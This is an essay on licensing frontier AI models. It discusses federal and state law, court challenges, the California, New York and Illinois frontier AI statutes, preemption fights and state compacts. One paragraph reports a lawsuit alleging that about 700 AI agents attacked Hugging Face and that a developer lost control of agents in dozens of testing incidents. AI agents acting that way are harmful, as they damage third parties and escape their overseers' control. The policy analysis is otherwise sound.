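A lawsuit can improve technical credibility even when the company loses, because it makes documents public. Without Lin's case, the public would not have known that the Pentagon's risk assessment was four pages long, or that its writer was still trying to close a deal with the company alleged to be a saboteur. Nobody got comparable documents about the Fable 5 ban. A director who expects a judge to read the file may also be more reluctant to overrule the testers.

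But a ruling does not necessarily convince people that politics played no part. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. President Biden appointed Lin. Opposite decisions four weeks apart make it easy for each side to dismiss the judge it dislikes. Henderson, appointed by a Republican, is a counterexample, but one judge is weak evidence.

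Courts are also far better at correcting refusals than approvals. A developer that loses a license can sue, but it is much less clear who can sue if the director approves a dangerous model as a favor to its maker. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion could not challenge the FDA's looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured them. A citizen worried about cyberattacks would probably be unable to sue for the same reason. An official who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore lean toward approval, which developers also want. Congress can reduce this bias by giving particular people, such as operators of power networks, a right to sue, although they would still have to show a concrete injury.

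Well-funded companies can also wear a regulator down with lawsuits. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors, finding that the agency had not properly assessed its costs. The SEC then put much more effort into economic analysis, and its later rules came more slowly. Better analysis is good, but the delay also benefits companies that prefer no rule. A frontier developer could spend as much on a few lawsuits as CAISI's annual budget.

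Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell e-cigarettes. In 2021 the agency refused applications for flavored liquids, and two companies challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That court suspended the refusals and later ruled against the agency. In April 2025, three and a half years after the refusals, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. Two months later it held that retailers could also challenge such refusals, which makes it easier for a manufacturer to find a plaintiff in a region whose judges it prefers.

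An AI statute could send all challenges to one court, as the 2018 supply chain act does, and set a short deadline for ruling. Judges would review only the agency's record unless there was evidence of bad faith, and a refused model would stay off the market until the court ruled. This would stop companies from choosing a favorable court and spare testers lengthy depositions. But a single panel of three judges, drawn at random, could then decide whether a president may stop a frontier model. The draw could determine the result in a close case, such as the one Anthropic lost in Washington by one vote.

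## Could the states license frontier models instead?

*Slaughter* doesn't apply to the states. It interprets Article II of the US Constitution, which gives federal executive power to the president, and each state organizes its own executive branch under its own constitution. A state could therefore give its AI licensing officials the for-cause removal protection that Congress can't give federal ones. The president also has no power to dismiss state officials.

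### Whom can a governor fire?

Most states split executive power among several officials. Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and 11 states also elect the official who regulates insurance.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity rates and issues permits to driverless taxi services, is a good model of an insulated state regulator. The governor appoints its five members for staggered six-year terms but can't fire them. Under the state constitution, only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

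Pennsylvania's courts protected an official whose job had less explicit protection. In January 2015 the new governor, Tom Wolf, fired Erik Arneson, whom his predecessor had just appointed to run the state's Office of Open Records. Arneson won his job back in the state supreme court because the legislature had given the post a fixed term and meant its holder to be independent.

Other state courts take a view closer to Chief Justice Roberts's. In 2016 North Carolina's supreme court struck down a law that let legislators appoint most members of three environmental commissions, whom the governor could dismiss only for cause. The court thought this left the governor too little control over people carrying out the law. An AI commission whose members could be dismissed only for cause would likely be upheld in California but might be struck down in North Carolina.

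### What the state laws require

No state has used this freedom to license frontier models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 are the main state laws on frontier AI. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare them. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The main differences are in the reporting deadlines, audits and fines:

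| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Illinois audit is the closest thing in state law to an outside check on developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor examines whether a developer has complied with the law and with its own safety plan. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did, but neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But incident reports are exempt from the state's public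 records law, and the public will get only anonymized summaries, the first due by January 2029.

None of this amounts to a license, because no official examines a model before release and decides whether to allow it. One section of the Illinois law comes closest. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers matters such as the company's contacts, not the model's safety. The requirement resembles the registration rule in the federal FRONTIER Act.

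Connecticut and Virginia have also passed laws on independent verification organizations, the private testing bodies that Freedman promotes. Under Connecticut's pilot program, the state approves organizations to assess AI systems, according to Wilf-Townsend. The pilot is part of a 39-section law that also covers companion chatbots, hiring software and whistleblower protections at frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. A state-approved verifier can vouch for a model, but the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

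### Attorneys general as enforcers

In all three frontier AI laws, the attorney general is the only official who can sue for penalties. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. California's law, SB 53, has no such bar, but it lets only whistleblowing employees sue, and only over retaliation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The group could not sue over the alleged violation.

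The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, so neither the president nor their governors can fire them. They have begun to use older laws against AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while cutting corners on testing.

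On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances and asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The fines may be small for a company of that size, but he also wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,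 2026).

That complaint sounds like the one people made about the Fable 5 ban, but Bonta had to publish his accusations and must prove them to a judge, and OpenAI can keep selling its models in the meantime. A lawsuit is much slower than a license, though, and it comes after the harm. It is also controlled by a politician who has to win elections.

### How far does a state's license reach?

A state may regulate what companies sell to its residents, even if the effects reach other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise almost all the pork that Californians eat. The justices rejected the pork producers' argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. But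 a state still can't favor its own companies over outsiders or directly regulate deals that take place entirely elsewhere.

California could therefore probably require a license before a developer offers a model to people in California. It would have a weaker legal case for requiring one before a company trained a model in Texas. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a Colorado law on similar grounds, claiming that it regulates out-of-state actors and burdens interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

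A state license would work better for models that stay on a company's servers than for published weights. A company can block accounts in one state, though some people would disguise their location. If a developer publishes weights from Texas, anyone in Sacramento can download them within hours. California could fine a company that does business there, but it couldn't remove the copies already downloaded.

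New York has already tried licensing an online technology. Since 2015, companies have needed a license from the state's Department of Financial Services to run a cryptocurrency business with New Yorkers. Several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving the state instead of applying, and customers elsewhere kept using them. Frontier developers would find it harder to leave because so many of their business customers are in New York or California. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

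If developers would not leave a large state, its rules might become the national standard, as California's often have for cars. Federal law lets California set stricter exhaust standards than the federal ones if Washington grants a waiver, and other states may copy them. Carmakers have often built all their cars to the stricter standard because making two versions costs more. AI developers have less reason to do so, since they can put extra safeguards on Californian accounts without training a new model. But if California refused to license a model, the developer might not launch it anywhere, because it would be illegal in the developer's biggest market.

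People in the other 49 states could reasonably object that they have no vote in California. *Slaughter* rests on the idea that voters should know whom to blame for a decision. A Texan who disliked California's refusal to license a model could blame California's licensers but would have no way to hold them accountable.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt, in the annual defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left that provision out too.

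On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. But overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, not just an executive order.

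The Justice Department's first case under the order was xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a 2024 state law. The law aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that businesses use to make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). All sides then asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law. The magistrate judge agreed, in an order that also temporarily stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. That order gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction once the state adopts final rules or a replacement law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*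 (2026).

The department's equal protection argument would do little against a safety license, which doesn't concern discrimination. But Colorado suspended its law before any judge had ruled on it, so a lawsuit can delay a state license even if its legal theory is weak. States can also win in court, as California did when a district judge refused to block AB 2013, its law on disclosing AI training data. xAI appealed that decision.

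The lawsuits and the order haven't discouraged legislators much. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. The Illinois legislature passed its law 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

An act of Congress would be a much bigger threat. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave alone laws on their use or deployment. On its face, that would rule out a state license for training a model and might allow one for releasing it. But the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main sponsors, said in a document that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", even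 though they apply partly to releases. Roll Call reported that state attorneys general would then enforce the federal standards.

That would keep some insulation, because a president who told federal officials to ignore a favored company's violations couldn't tell the state attorneys general to do the same. But a state couldn't set a stricter standard. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this turning today's floor into "a federal ceiling". The three-year pause would also cover several generations of models. Companies do have a fair complaint about needing fifty different licenses, since a model that passed in 49 states might still be illegal in one.

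The outline of the SAFE AI Act, published in November, would instead let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones. Under such a law, a state license could exist alongside whatever Congress required. The Illinois law already allows for a federal system. A developer can satisfy most of its state duties by complying with a federal law that requires independent audits and that the state has judged at least equivalent. This avoids duplicate paperwork while letting the state step back in if the federal rules get weaker.

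### A license that can't stop a federal ban

A state license would not have kept Fable 5 online. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state's permission. California licenses cannabis shops, but selling cannabis there is still a federal crime, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that federal drug law applied even to patients who grew cannabis legally under California law. If California had tested and licensed Fable 5 in May, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have sent the same letter in June, though the state's test results would at least have been public.

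A state license would help far more if a president pushed through a dangerous model as a favor to its maker. Outsiders can rarely challenge an approval in court, but a state with its own licensing law could refuse to license the model. State licensing therefore protects the public from lax federal decisions, but a developer facing a federal ban would have to rely on the courts.

### Would people trust a state's decision?

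State officials interfere for political reasons too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. He called the rankings a deceptive business practice. If Missouri had licensed chatbots, an official like Bailey could have threatened the companies' licenses as well as investigating them. Licensing by all fifty states would give politicians fifty agencies to interfere with, though none would have the reach of the Commerce Department's export controls.

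The states also lack the people to test models. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and Illinois to its emergency management agency. These offices have experience with floods and wildfires but have had no reason to employ many people who can attack a language model. A state could hire testers from universities, and Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law.

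The House bill on CAISI could bar states, as well as federal agencies, from using the center's results to regulate a developer. States would then have to repeat the work or do without the results.

### Do insulated state regulators resist the industry?

California's utility regulators were protected from dismissal but were still close to the utilities they regulated. Michael Peevey, a former president of the utility Southern California Edison, led the Public Utilities Commission for twelve years. Emails made public in 2014 showed that executives of another utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, had lobbied him and his staff over which judge would hear one of the company's rate cases. The company had good reason to want the commission's favor, since one of its gas pipelines had exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. Peevey left when his term ended in December 2014.

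Ten states elect their utility commissioners instead, so economists can compare elected regulators with appointed ones. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) used nearly four decades of electricity prices and found that households paid less in states with elected regulators. They reasoned that voters choosing a governor rarely think about electricity, so a governor can appoint commissioners who please the utilities with little political risk, whereas bills are the main issue when voters choose the commissioners directly. Some studies from the 1980s had found little or no difference between the two systems, and low prices aren't always good for customers in the long run. John Formby and colleagues (1995) found that utilities in states with elected commissioners had lower bond ratings, so those utilities probably paid more to borrow for new power plants.

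Elections also bring campaign money. In 2019 the parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility disclosed that it had given about $10.7 million to political groups in 2014, when two seats on the state's elected commission were open. The candidates those groups supported won both seats. But voters can still vote against the industry's interests if they care enough. In November 2025 Georgians angry about their power bills replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats, who each got about 60% of the vote.

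Long terms seem to help. Clare Leaver (2009) found that states with shorter terms for utility commissioners had fewer rate reviews and higher household bills, probably because commissioners who soon need a new job or reappointment try to avoid complaints from the companies. This supports giving state AI licensers long terms, which Congress can no longer guarantee to federal ones. None of this is direct evidence about AI. Households get an electricity bill every month, but few people would notice if a state licensed a model too easily, so elections would probably do less to discipline AI licensers.

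Another risk is that the industry runs its own licensing board, as many professions do. In North Carolina, dentists elected six of the eight members of the board that licenses dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening in shopping malls, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop. The FTC accused the board of breaking antitrust law, and in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC by six to three. It held that a state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if other state officials actively supervise it and can veto or change its decisions.

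A state might want engineers from the leading AI developers on its board, because they know the most. If they formed a majority, a company refused a license could sue under antitrust law, unless state officials reviewed the substance of each decision. The FTC could sue too, and since *Slaughter* it has answered to the president. A president who wanted to stop a state AI board could then use an FTC lawsuit against it, so states would do well to keep developers' employees in the minority.

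States also compete for companies. After a 1978 Supreme Court ruling let banks charge customers nationwide the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state, South Dakota dropped its limit on rates and Citibank moved its credit card business there. If other states had to accept a state's AI license, states would have a similar incentive to loosen their rules. Basing the license requirement on where a developer's customers are avoids most of this problem, since a developer can't escape California's rules by moving its headquarters to Texas. The developer could still threaten to take jobs and data centers elsewhere. According to Levy, governors vetoed or derailed some of the broader state AI bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

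### Sharing the work between states

States have pooled their technical review before. In October 2020, during the dispute over COVID vaccines, California set up a panel of scientists to check any vaccine the FDA authorized, and other western states joined. The panel ran no trials. It reviewed Pfizer's data and the FDA's analysis, which were good enough for outsiders to check, and endorsed the vaccine two days after the FDA authorized it.

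For AI, the states would need a laboratory, because there is no comparable body of public evidence. If California, New York and Illinois split the cost of a laboratory with a budget the size of CAISI's, each would pay about $3.3 million a year. They could require developers to give the laboratory access to new models as a condition of doing business in all three states, and publish how many attacks the testers tried and how many worked. A president could not stop the laboratory from publishing by replacing its director. The federal government could still withhold classified information about how foreign hackers operate, so the laboratory would be better at measuring what a model can do than at judging who might exploit it.

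The states could go further and create a joint licensing body through a compact, a formal agreement between states. More than 40 states already belong to one for life insurance, which lets an insurer submit a new policy to a single commission whose approval is valid in all of them. A shared AI license would answer the complaint about fifty sets of rules. But Colorado's supreme court held in 2020 that the legislature could not let the insurance commission override state statutes, so an AI compact would be legally safer if each state wrote the limits on risk into its own law.

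The Constitution forbids states to make compacts without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court requires consent only for agreements that encroach on federal power. The insurance compact operates without it. A compact to license AI models important to national defense might well need consent, and the president could veto the bill granting it.

If Congress did consent, the compact might insulate licensing in an unusual way. In 1980 Congress let Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington form a council to plan the Northwest's electricity supply, and its plan guides what a federal power agency buys. The four governors appoint the members. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that the members were state officials, so the president did not have to appoint them. An AI council could work similarly, with testers and licensers who owed their jobs to several governors from different parties.

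The current Supreme Court might object if such a council enforced federal law. In 1997 it struck down a law that made local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers, partly because the president had no real control over the sheriffs. The council would be legally safer if it enforced the states' own laws, as states do in nuclear regulation. Under a 1959 law, the NRC has handed the licensing of most radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and factories, to about 40 states, which run it under state law, while the NRC still licenses reactors. The NRC can take the power back if a state's program falls short, and its commissioners now answer to the president, so states that licensed AI models under a similar agreement could lose that power after a dispute with the White House.
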